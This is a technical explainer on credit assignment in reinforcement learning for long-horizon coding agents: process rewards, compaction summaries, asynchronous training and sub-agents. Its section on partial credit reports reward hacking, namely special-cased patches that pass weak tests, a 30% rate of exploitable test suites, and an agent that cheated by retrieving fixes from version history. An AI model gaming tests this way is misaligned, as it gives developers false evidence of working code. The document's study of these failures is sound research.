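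Running the tests in the agent's own sandbox after each edit would make the agent wait, so Cui and colleagues give every attempt a second sandbox with the same starting state. Whenever a command changes the project's files, the second sandbox replays the command and runs the tests while the agent keeps working. In 9,600 training attempts, the tests ran about four times per attempt, and each run took roughly nine seconds including the replay. This delayed the end of an attempt by 2.07 seconds on average, while the model spent 327 seconds generating text.

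Each action gets the change in potential that it caused, plus a share of later changes, so that a search can earn credit for the edit it made possible. SWE-MILE adds this to the RLOO advantage of the whole attempt:

$$A_t=A^{\text{RLOO}}+r_t+0.2\sum_{u=t+1}^{T}0.9^{\,u-t}\,r_u$$

A malformed tool call costs another 0.25.

Attempt B from the previous section, for example, found the faulty line in the duration bug, but its edit broke "1:30". Only one of the eight attempts passed, so RLOO gives every step of B an advantage of −0.14. Suppose B opened the right file at step 5, after a search had listed it, and the project has one Fail-to-Pass test and 100 Pass-to-Pass tests, of which B's edit at step 6 breaks one. Under SWE-MILE, opening the file earns 0.04, plus 0.03 for the edit that follows, so the advantage of step 5 rises to −0.07. The edit raises the test potential to 0.895, which earns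 0.18, so the advantage of step 6 rises to +0.04. SWE-MILE halves the penalty for opening the right file, but it also mildly reinforces an edit that broke working code.

### Does the 1999 guarantee still hold?

The guarantee doesn't cover SWE-MILE, because the method never subtracts the final potential. A failed attempt that fixes three of four Fail-to-Pass tests and breaks nothing therefore keeps a reward of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If we ignore rewards for files, a policy that solves a task half the time and otherwise fixes nothing averages 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60. A policy that solves the task only 45% of the time but otherwise fixes three of four tests averages 0.62, so the less reliable policy scores higher.

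Propagating credit backward with a fading weight also prevents losses and later gains from cancelling. If a refactoring breaks half of the existing tests and another edit repairs them 20 steps later, the test potential falls by 0.35 and then rises by 0.35, so the two changes cancel in a full sum. But in SWE-MILE, the first edit gets −0.07 for the damage and less than +0.002 for the recovery. This discourages edits that temporarily break something, even though large changes to a code base often require them.

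For tasks in which the agent writes a whole project from a specification, SWE-MILE uses the number of passing tests as the potential. It clips each step's change to between −6 and +3, then multiplies it by 0.1. An agent could therefore make ten tests pass one at a time, break all ten with one edit, and start over. Each cycle would gain 10 and lose 6 before the multiplication, so the total would grow without any progress. The update would still discourage this, because the edit that breaks the tests gets a credit of −0.6, and the gains in the next ten steps offset only about 0.12 of that. SWE-MILE is protected from this loop because it credits each action mainly for its immediate effect, which is also why it penalizes the refactoring.

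These distortions are limited in bug fixing because the rewards are small. A perfect fix raises the potential by 0.25 in total, while the outcome advantage can reach 1. When Cui and colleagues tried larger weights, scores rose and then fell, more sharply when the weight on tests was too large. The method therefore has to be justified by its results.

### How much the extra credit helped

Cui and colleagues compared SWE-MILE with their own implementations of other methods. One was SWE-TRACE (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which has a language model grade each finished attempt against a checklist. GiGPO and GraphGPO, which compare attempts that reach the same state, received the same test results from a second sandbox as SWE-MILE but use them differently. The bug-fixing columns show results for Qwen3.5-9B. The results for NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent writes a whole project, are for a larger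 model with 35 billion parameters.

| Training method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns on Verified | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 | 28.0 |
| G-RA | 57.9 | 34.1 | 107.4 | – |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 34.7 | 93.5 | – |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 35.1 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 36.6 | 117.3 | 30.9 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 | 33.1 |

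SWE-MILE beat GRPO by between five and six points on each benchmark. The potentials account for only part of that gain. With both potentials removed and the rest of the recipe unchanged, the model scored 59.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 34.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which is 4.4 and 4.6 points lower than with the full recipe. Removing only the test potential lowered the scores by 3.1 and 3.5 points, and removing only the file potential lowered them by 1.8 and 1.3. Removing backward credit lowered them by 2.4 and 1.0.

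The potentials also made attempts shorter. The agent trained with them averaged 81.8 turns on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 115.5 for the agent trained without them. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't discourage extra exploration, because a successful attempt earns the same reward however long it takes.

As in other work on credit assignment, the baseline may be too low. Liu and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward on cleaned-up tasks, and its score rose from 56.2 to 65.7 on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.9 to 39.6 on SWE-bench Pro. These final scores are slightly higher than SWE-MILE's, though the gains are slightly smaller. The two projects used different training tasks, agent software and step limits, and Liu and colleagues excluded 17 SWE-bench Verified problems, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods. The results do show that an agent can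 reach this level without credit for individual steps. Both projects picked their best checkpoint by benchmark score. Neither combined step-level credit with cleaned-up tasks, so it is unclear whether their gains would add together.

SWE-MILE also does little for tasks on which every attempt fails. In bug fixing, Cui and colleagues discard groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, so the potentials refine credit only where the attempts already differ in outcome. In whole-project tasks, they keep a group if its attempts pass different numbers of tests.

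Tests also take much longer to run on whole projects. Each test run took 309 seconds on average, and an attempt needed about 27 of them, which adds up to 2.3 hours of testing for 29 minutes of work by the agent. Cui and colleagues ran four extra sandboxes per attempt in parallel and merged some test runs, but only 35% of attempts had all their results when the agent finished. The remaining results usually arrived before the next update, because other attempts in the batch were still running. The two-second delay in bug fixing therefore depends on test suites that finish quickly.

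### Checklists, milestones and separate training

Tests show whether the code works, but they can't distinguish a well-aimed search from an aimless one if neither has led to an edit yet. SWE-TRACE tries to judge this with a language model. For each issue, one model writes a checklist of which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of change to expect, and how many steps are reasonable. The checklist also covers habits, such as not repeating a check that has already proved useless. Another model then gives the finished attempt a score s between 0 and 1. With a margin m between ½ and 1, the reward is

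$$R=\begin{cases}(1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ m+(1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests pass}\end{cases}$$

With m = 0.8, failed attempts score between 0 and 0.2 and successful ones between 0.8 and 1, so the judge cannot rank a failure above a success. But every step in an attempt still gets the same advantage. The checklist mainly helps rank attempts with the same test result.

The margin also gives no protection when every attempt in a group fails, because the judge's scores then determine the whole update. If the judge scores seven failures at 0.5 and one at 0.6, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the higher-scored failure an advantage of +2.65, again the same as for a lone success.

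Han and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the checklist scored 38.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.2% when trained on test results alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 63.5% and 61.1%. The smaller model had scored 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so training on test results alone lowered its score, and training with the checklist raised it by only 1.1 points. Still, Cui and colleagues found a similar advantage over GRPO, 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, using a different judge and different tasks.

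Another approach divides an attempt into segments at *milestones*, which are recognizable achievements such as picking up an object or heating it in ALFWorld. BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), detects each milestone with a yes-or-no check. It rewards progress within each segment and compares attempts at two scales, so a failure late in the task doesn't count against an early segment that went well. On long ALFWorld tasks, the paper reports a success rate of 92.9%, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The share of attempts that contributed to learning rose from 23.7% to 82.0%.

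BEACON's experiments don't include software, where milestones are harder to define. A household task has a known sequence of objects and actions, but a bug may have only one Fail-to-Pass test, which keeps failing through 30 steps of useful investigation and then passes after a single edit. In that case, the test marks the moment of success but divides the attempt into only two parts.

Training can also treat finding the fault and repairing it as separate skills. *DeRL-SWE* first trains a model only to repair code, and tells it where the fault is. It then trains both skills together by sampling several repairs for each location that the model proposes. A location's reward is the fraction of its repairs that pass the tests, so if three of four pass, the reward is 0.75. This avoids the need to invent a separate measure of progress. It is the branching method from the previous section with only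 one branch point, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. The paper proves that the resulting estimate of the policy gradient is correct on average.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 47.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one patch per issue, and 61.8% when it could generate several patches and select one. However, the method depends on a fixed order of work, and an agent that moves back and forth between reading, testing and editing has no single point where locating ends and repair begins.

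*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly trains repair with the correct files in the prompt, then adds irrelevant files to prepare the model for imperfect searches. *SWE-Ladder* gives a teacher model different information for locating, reproducing and repairing a fault. It keeps the agent free-form and sorts its steps by the tools they use. The method also improved results in a second agent framework, OpenHands, where the score rose from 13.0% to 17.6%.

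### Does partial credit train the wrong goal?

All these rewards are proxies for what the developers want, and training can increase a proxy reward without bringing the agent closer to that goal. Suppose an agent "fixes" the duration bug with a line that returns minus 90 whenever the input is exactly "-1:30". If the hidden tests check "-1:30" and "-0:45", a pass-or-fail reward gives this patch nothing, but partial credit rewards it for passing one of the two tests. The file potential has a similar bias, because it rewards looking at the files the original developers changed, even if a solution elsewhere would work as well.

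The tests themselves are often flawed. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks from three public collections. All of the tasks had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. The researchers gave a language-model agent the fix, the tests and a sandbox. The agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches and scored them with the program that computes rewards in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required behavior that was not described in the issue.

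The audit relies on a model to judge which patches are wrong, and a policy won't necessarily learn a loophole that a dedicated agent can find. The audit also counts against pass-or-fail rewards, since the wrong patches passed every test. Partial credit makes the problem worse in one respect, because a patch that exploits a weak test can receive some reward without passing all the others.

Developers can respond by improving the tests. Liu and colleagues had weak test suites strengthened until they rejected the known wrong patches while still accepting the original fix. This worked for 4,909 of the 5,351 suites. They then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones. The model with stronger tests scored 59.1 on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never got above 55.5 in 350 updates. During training, the model with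 stronger tests seemed to learn more slowly. By update 250 it had mastered 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other, but some of the other model's apparent mastery must have been patches that passed without fixing the bug.

This experiment used pass-or-fail rewards and probably one training run per version, since most comparisons in the paper do. It shows that weak tests harm training, but whether strong tests make partial credit safer is an open question.

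Stronger tests don't help against an agent that copies the real fix. Liu and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter agent cheated in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, mostly by retrieving the fix from the project's version history. Its apparent solve rate fell from 65% to 50% after the researchers removed the later history and blocked network access.

The final scores are also evidence for partial credit. SWE-MILE's agents earned rewards for partial fixes in training, yet they completely fixed more bugs on the benchmarks, which gave no credit for partial fixes. If the agents had merely learned to collect partial credit, their scores should have stagnated, as G-RA's did. This answers the objection for partial credit with small weights, on the kind of bug in the benchmarks. It doesn't rule out patches that exploit weak tests, because the benchmarks use the same kind of tests.

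Even sound tests measure only what someone thought to check, so untested qualities, such as whether the next developer can understand the code, receive no reward at any step. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that their potential gives all tests in a category equal weight, so fixing a core function can receive as little reward as fixing an error message.

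## How are attempts longer than the context window trained on?

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. At 2,000 tokens per step, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 64 steps. GLM-5.2's window of one million tokens, five times its predecessor's according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, holds about 500 steps. An attempt of 3,000 steps needs 6 million tokens. Agents get past the limit through compaction, which replaces most of the history with a summary when the window is nearly full.

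The training update needs the probability of each token given the text that was in the model's context when it wrote that token. Compaction rewrites that context, so the training software can't treat the attempt as one long document. It has to split the attempt into *segments*, within which text is only added to the context.

Compaction also adds a new kind of action, writing the summary. The summary determines what the agent knows for the rest of the attempt, so a missing sentence can cause a failure hundreds of steps later. Suppose the duration bug is part of a much larger job, and the context window fills up just after the agent's fix for "-1:30" has broken "1:30". If the summary records only that the fix is done, the agent moves on, and the attempt fails even if every later action is sensible.

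*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) measured how much summaries matter by changing only the model that wrote an agent's summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 55.5% with the best of three summarizers and 49.0% with the worst, although it needed only about one summary per attempt.

### Cursor's self-summarization

*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, to write its own summaries. When an attempt reaches a fixed number of tokens, the software inserts a request to summarize. The model reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, and continues from that summary and other saved information, such as its plan and the remaining tasks. Training then applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

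This extends the crude rule of outcome-only training to summaries, so when an attempt fails, training makes even its good summaries less likely. But summarizing well is largely a habit, since file paths, failed approaches and unfinished work are worth recording in almost any task. The toy calculations in the section on noise suggest that a final reward can teach habits even in long attempts.

Cassano and Rush report that self-summarization halved the error caused by compaction, compared with a carefully tuned summarization prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the tuned prompt produced more than 5,000. The result held whether the software triggered compaction at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The developer measured this on hard tasks from CursorBench, its internal benchmark, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

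In one attempt they describe, an early version of the model spent 170 turns getting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and at one point summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary listed the fixes so far, the remaining problem (the program still stopped before drawing a single frame), and suggestions for finding the cause. The model eventually solved the task.

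### Carrying the final reward across segments

CompactionRL, published in July 2026, also gives every segment the attempt's final reward. Li and colleagues decided against a separate reward for good summaries because a hand-designed measure of quality may miss details that the agent later needs. Compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in a window of 64,000 or 80,000. The agent then continues with the summary and an exact copy of its last two steps. Compaction can happen at most three times, so an attempt can fill up to four windows.

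Unlike group-relative methods, CompactionRL uses a critic, and this makes a token's distance from the end matter. Under generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the final reward has a weight of (γλ)<sup>k</sup> for a token k places before the end. The critic's changes in prediction supply the rest of the credit. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and adjust λ to the length l:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{1.5\,l},\qquad \lambda^{l}\approx e^{-1/1.5}\approx 0.51$$

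Setting λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the segment's length in tokens, leaves the first token with about half of the reward's weight, whether the segment has 1,000 tokens or 50,000. The rule comes from *VAPO*, which argues that any fixed λ suits only some lengths because it leaves too much noise in short texts and too much critic error in long ones. The constant 1.5 can be changed, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) got its best results with 0.4, which leaves the first token with only about 8% of the weight.

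Calculating each segment separately causes an error. The software places the final reward at the end of every segment, as if the task had ended there, so actions and summaries early in the attempt seem much closer to the result than they were. To correct this, CompactionRL shrinks the advantages in earlier segments:

$$\hat A_{s,i}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

A<sup>local</sup> is the advantage of token i calculated within segment s alone, and N<sub>>s</sub> is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later segments, excluding tool output. The table shows the reward's weight in an attempt with two equally long segments, ignoring the short summary between them.

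| Position of the token | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start of segment 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| End of segment 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Start of segment 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| End of segment 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction makes token weights rise smoothly toward the end. Without it, the last token of segment 1 counts twice as much as the next token, which is closer to the result.

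Li and colleagues call this an approximation of GAE over the whole attempt. It gives the final reward the right weight but shrinks the rest of the credit in earlier segments. If an edit in segment 1 immediately raises the critic's prediction by 0.25, GAE over the whole attempt would count the full increase, while the corrected formula counts about 0.13. The formula also leaves out the change in the critic's prediction from just before a summary to just after it. A drop there would be direct evidence that the summary had lost something important. An exact calculation would include this change, but it would have to work backward from the last segment to the first. Li and colleagues chose the approximation so that they could process all segments in parallel.

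How much credit reaches the start of a long attempt also depends on what l measures. The paper calls it "the response length", which could mean the length of one segment or of the whole attempt. In an attempt with four equal segments, the first token keeps about 7% of the reward's weight if l is the length of one segment, and half if it is the length of the whole attempt.

### How much training with compaction helped

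The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained to imitate a stronger model's attempts. Compaction was allowed during testing for all the scores below. SUPO, the group-relative method from the section on comparing attempts, gives all segments the same advantage. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on difficult command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
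|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL, summaries excluded from the update | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL without the correction between segments | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL, without equal weight for every token | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

CompactionRL gained 6.6 and 4.9 points over the starting model, but ordinary reinforcement learning gained 2.7 and 2.3 without compaction in training. Giving credit to the summaries added 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about four of the 200 tasks, and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The scores are averages over three evaluation runs, which varied by up to 2.8 points for some results. Li and colleagues repeated CompactionRL's training with two random seeds and got similar results.

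Changing how segments are weighted in the update caused the largest drop in performance. If every segment counts equally, the tokens in summaries have far too much influence, because a summary is much shorter than the work it describes. Equal weighting also makes attempts with more compactions count more. CompactionRL avoids both effects by averaging over tokens instead of segments.

Results from a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, show why training should include compaction if the agent will use it later. Reinforcement learning without compaction raised the model's SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5%. With compaction switched on for the test, however, the trained model scored only 48.2%, less than the untrained model with compaction (50.5%). The model trained with CompactionRL scored 56.0%. Training with compaction is also somewhat worse if the agent will run without it. With a window of 160,000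 tokens and no compaction, GLM-4.5-Air trained with CompactionRL scored 61.8%, while a model trained for that window scored 64.0%.

The summaries improved slightly, averaging 3.52 out of 5 with Claude Opus 5 as judge, compared with 3.30 for the model trained without compaction. In one of that model's failed attempts, the summary still listed a database error that a later test run had shown to be resolved, so the agent kept trying to fix it. CompactionRL's summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas Cursor's are much shorter than its baseline's, so there is no agreement yet on how much a summary should keep.

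These experiments provide little evidence about long chains of summaries. The trained GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks without compaction, 65.3% with one compaction, and only 66.4% when allowed three. An attempt of 3,000 steps would fill about 75 windows of 80,000 tokens. If each summary had a 1% chance of permanently losing something essential, fewer than half of such attempts would finish without a loss. An agent can often recover lost information by rereading the files, but a rejected design or the reason for a decision may exist only in the summary.

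Li and colleagues say CompactionRL was used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model developed by Z.ai. Three of the researchers did the work as interns at the company. The paper reports no comparison showing what the method contributed to the model.

### Letting the agent decide when to summarize

Compacting an agent's history at a token limit can interrupt it in the middle of debugging, when it still needs the details. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a command to compact its history whenever it chooses, for instance after finding the cause of a bug. Training then also has to assign credit to the agent's choice of when to compact.

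The untrained model rarely used the compaction command, even when its instructions explained when to do so. Reinforcement learning can't reward an action that never occurs, so the researchers first produced examples. While the agent worked, GPT-5.5-Codex checked its decisions about when to compact, its summaries, and its next actions. It replaced bad ones before the sandbox executed them, so the rest of the attempt continued from the corrected version. The researchers trained the agent to imitate 1,052 of these attempts, then trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward. Every segment of an attempt received the same advantage.

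The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after imitation and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning. The agent also compacted its context on 58.5% of tasks, up from 44.3%, and the share of summaries without a concrete next action fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. No reward targeted either change, so the agent seems to have learned something about summarizing from the final result alone.

Most of the higher score probably reflects better coding, though. The researchers ran the same trained model again but ignored its requests to compact. Its score fell by only 1.9 points with a budget of $4 per task, but by 19.9 points with $0.10, because each step costs more when the history isn't shortened. Compaction mainly saved money here, which is plausible for tasks that already fit into the model's window of 256,000 tokens.

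AutoCompact also beat a version of CompactionRL that scored 32.7%, but the comparison favors AutoCompact because the CompactionRL agent had to compact its context at 16,000 tokens. AutoCompact's training attempts ended after at most 50 steps or 32,000 tokens.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Long attempts also cause a scheduling problem. *PEARL* (2026) found that generating attempts took 81.8% of the time spent training an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks, even with four times as many processors for generation as for updates. Asynchronous training keeps the processors busy while slow attempts finish, but a group still can't be used in an update until its last attempt ends.

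Suppose that seven attempts at a task take ten minutes each, the eighth takes an hour, and training updates the model every five minutes. The seven finished attempts wait through ten updates for the eighth, so they are stale by the time training uses them. Compaction makes this worse because some attempts fill one context window and others fill four. Larger groups also take longer to finish. If durations follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of eight attempts takes 2.7 times the average and the slowest of 32 takes 4.1 times. Large groups produce a learning signal more often on hard tasks, but their attempts are staler.

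*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which makes one attempt per task instead of a group and trains on it as soon as it ends. In the example, the seven short attempts would enter training at once. The hour-long attempt would still be stale, because the policy that wrote its first tokens would be twelve updates old. Like Liu and colleagues' method, SAO therefore weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it. For coding, it ignores any token that has become more than four times as likely or less than a fifth as likely. GRPO trained stably with this filter, even though it still used groups, but collapsed after about 160 updates without it.

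SAO needs a critic because it has no group average to use as a baseline. To make the critic's predictions reliable, Hou and colleagues trained it on much more data before reinforcement learning began, then updated it twice for every policy update. They froze its attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, because these had made updates unstable. They also had the critic skip tool output, which the model didn't write, and link the end of each action directly to the start of the next.

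Simpler substitutes did worse. Using the average of a task's last eight rewards as the baseline gave 79.8% on AIME 2025 math problems with a Python tool, compared with 97.3% for SAO. After 400 updates, a critic that judged whole steps gave 87.3%, compared with 89.8% for one that judged individual tokens.

On SWE-bench Verified, SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the filter reached 27.0%. Both methods used 128 attempts per batch, but SAO's attempts covered 128 tasks and GRPO's covered only 16, so some of the difference may come from the greater variety of tasks. A critic also provides little training signal on tasks the model never solves. If the critic correctly predicts that the model will fail a task, a failed attempt has an advantage close to 0, as it would in a group where every attempt failed.

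Another reason CompactionRL adopts SAO's single attempts and critic is that each attempt continues from a different summary after compaction, and a critic can evaluate each situation separately. CompactionRL beat SUPO by 4.6 and 4.9 points with a nearly identical number of attempts. It took 23 hours and SUPO took 25, so waiting for groups added little time at this length. The two methods differ in both grouping and credit assignment, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

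Developers can also reduce staleness by updating the policy during attempts or limiting how long attempts run. Cursor keeps its groups but loads new weights into the generating program mid-attempt, so a more recent policy generates the later tokens. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, loads new weights between the agent's steps and ends every attempt after 300 turns or one hour. A time limit controls staleness but excludes the longest tasks from training.

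### Dividing the work among sub-agents

An agent can also keep its history short by delegating. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an earlier model in Moonshot AI's Kimi series, does this with Agent Swarm, in which a coordinator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel and report back. Training then has to divide credit among agents as well as steps. If the final answer is wrong, one sub-agent may have made the mistake while the others did good work, or the coordinator may have given them the wrong tasks.

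Moonshot AI avoids this problem by training only the coordinator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and their output is excluded from the update. To the coordinator, a sub-agent is a tool and its report is the tool's output. If the coordinator takes 20 steps and ten sub-agents take 100 steps each, the attempt has 1,020 steps, but training divides credit among only the coordinator's 20.

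The coordinator's reward depends mainly on the final result. Early in training, it also includes two smaller rewards. The first is for creating sub-agents, because the coordinator otherwise tends to learn to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to create many sub-agents for no purpose, so the second is for the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Neither reward cancels out as potential-based shaping does, so either could favor a worse policy. Moonshot AI reduces both to zero over the course of training.

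Training also limits the number of *critical steps*, which approximates how long the work takes. For each stage, the software counts the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t}\Bigl(S_t^{\text{main}}+\max_i S_{t,i}^{\text{sub}}\Bigr)$$

If the coordinator spends one step starting three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Adding another sub-agent for a trivial subtask doesn't change the count, but splitting the 40-step subtask into two of 20 steps reduces it to 21.

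Moonshot AI reports that the swarm raised the score on WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, from 72.7% to 79.0% and answered up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. The single agent reached 74.9% when it discarded its old history whenever the context window filled up, so most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from managing the context rather than from dividing the work among agents.

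Frozen sub-agents also don't learn from the task. If one of them keeps misreading test output, the coordinator can only learn to word its requests differently or to check the reports. The developers have to improve the sub-agents in separate training, which has the usual credit assignment problem. *Kimi K2.5*'s main results include swarm scores only for search tasks, whose parts are mostly independent. In a software project, two sub-agents can each finish their own subtask and still produce changes that don't work together, and the reward for completed subtasks would count both as successes.

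## What changes when a project lasts months?

A stronger version of Steve Newman's worry about learning one bit per month is that a reward at the end becomes useless for training once projects last months. This claim combines four problems: long attempts take a lot of computation, their results come late, a final test doesn't measure much of what makes a project good, and nobody can run a real project eight times to compare the results. Faster agents and more computers help with the computation and the delay, but they don't make the final test a better measure of the project's quality.

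### How long training would have to wait

Suppose training takes 500 updates and each update waits for a new batch of attempts. Training would take 1,000 days if each attempt lasted 48 hours, and 45,000 days, or about 123 years, if each lasted 90 days.

Developers avoid much of this wait through asynchronous training, in which new attempts continue while the model is being updated. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks estimates that training on slightly stale attempts loses a few percent, far less than it gains by keeping the processors busy. But he is describing sessions of five to ten minutes or somewhat longer and updates that take five to fifteen minutes, so a typical attempt is only an update or two old when it is used for training.

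When attempts take longer, developers must either wait longer for training to finish or train on attempts from older versions of the policy. If a new batch starts every day and each attempt takes 90 days, the policy has changed 90 times by the time a batch finishes. The table shows how long 500 updates take if no attempt may be more than eight updates old, the limit in Liu and colleagues' full run. The last column shows how old attempts would be if all 500 updates had to finish within a year.

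| Length of an attempt | Each update waits for new attempts | Overlapping, at most 8 updates old | Age of attempts if training takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 250 days | 32 days | less than 1 update |
| 48 hours | 1,000 days | 127 days | 3 updates |
| 90 days | 123 years | 15.6 years | 163 updates |

Overlapping the attempts makes training practical when each one takes 48 hours, but when each takes 90 days, the choice is still between 15 years of training and extremely stale data. Loading new weights into the agent during an attempt makes its later actions less stale, but its earliest actions are as stale as before. These include the choice of architecture, which may matter most.

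However, a project that takes people three months need not take an agent three months. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work through stretches of the development history of seven open-source projects. An average stretch contained 14 pieces of work, and the original developers had changed about 570 lines for each piece. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, got through a stretch in 2.7 hours and 1,891 turns, though it did much of the work incorrectly. In Moonshot AI's demonstration, Kimi K2.6 made about 330 tool calls per hour. At that speed, an attempt of 5,000 steps takes 15 hours, and 500 updates would take about 40 days with the same limit on staleness.

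The 123-year figure therefore applies only if the attempt itself has to last 90 days. That can happen when the agent has to wait for something outside the sandbox that a faster model wouldn't speed up, such as a colleague's review, a month of real traffic, or complaints from users who have upgraded.

### What the computation would cost

Deng and colleagues report that one of these runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $88. At the same cost per run, training for 500 updates with 128 runs each (64,000 runs in total) would cost about $5.6 million.

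But 128 attempts may not be enough. In the toy case where all steps share the same weights and only one choice matters, the noise equals the signal after 4T − 1 attempts, where T is the number of turns per attempt. At 1,891 turns, that is 7,563 attempts per update, and 500 updates would cost about $330 million. If the policy instead has to learn a habit that affects the whole project, a handful of attempts per update is enough in the toy case, however long they are. Both calculations assume that half of all attempts succeed, and the cost rises steeply if mistakes accumulate until successes are rare. Even $330 million isn't obviously too much for the largest AI companies, so cost alone does not make training impossible at this length.

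### Cotra's effective horizon length

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, included how long feedback takes in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Her report, announced in *Draft report on AI timelines*, starts from estimates of computation in biological systems such as the human brain, which she calls "biological anchors". It then estimates how much computation it would take to train a comparable model.

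One of the inputs is the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model has to process, on average, before one can tell with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon, because the next word shows at once whether the prediction was right. Running a company might have a horizon of years. In simplified form, the training computation is

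$$C = F\times H\times N$$

where F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of samples that training needs, which grows with the size of the model. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 90 days of continuous work multiplies the computation by 2,160. Cotra didn't commit to one value for H and considered horizons from seconds to years.

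The formula expresses the main reason to expect trouble with long projects. If nothing before the final verdict shows whether a change helped, every sample requires a complete project. But a three-month project doesn't necessarily have a three-month horizon.

In the toy cases with attempts of 5,000 steps, telling whether a change to a general habit helped takes about five attempts, or 26,000 steps of experience. Telling whether a change to a single decision helped can take 20,000 attempts, or 100 million steps. By Cotra's definition, the effective horizons of the two tasks differ by a factor of almost 4,000, even though the tasks are equally long. The effective horizon also depends on the training method. A good critic or a test suite that runs after each edit can show that a change was harmful long before the project ends, which shortens the horizon without shortening the project.

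A more basic objection is that a model doesn't have to learn everything at the same horizon. A pretrained coding model already knows how to program, and may need long projects only for what it can't learn from shorter tasks. A million training samples with a 90-day horizon take 2.16 billion hours of experience. If the model can instead learn nearly everything from a million one-hour samples and the rest from 1,000 projects of 90 days, the total is 3.16 million hours, almost 700 times less. Experiments would have to show whether so few long samples are enough, and therefore whether the formula's large multiplier applies.

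The horizon is also measured in experience rather than calendar time. An agent that waits a month for user complaints processes almost nothing while it waits, so the wait hardly affects C, although it delays training by a month.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's forecast underestimated the annual growth in effective computation. That error concerns how much computation developers would have, so it doesn't settle how much a long project requires.

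### Running the same project twice

Group-relative training needs repeated attempts at the same prompt, and in the Sequoia interview Dzhulgakov gives 16 or 128 as typical numbers for simulated tasks. Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users, but it gets only one attempt per request because a user wants the job done once. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says the company ships a model updated from these reactions every few hours. He expects to lengthen that interval as the model takes on longer tasks.

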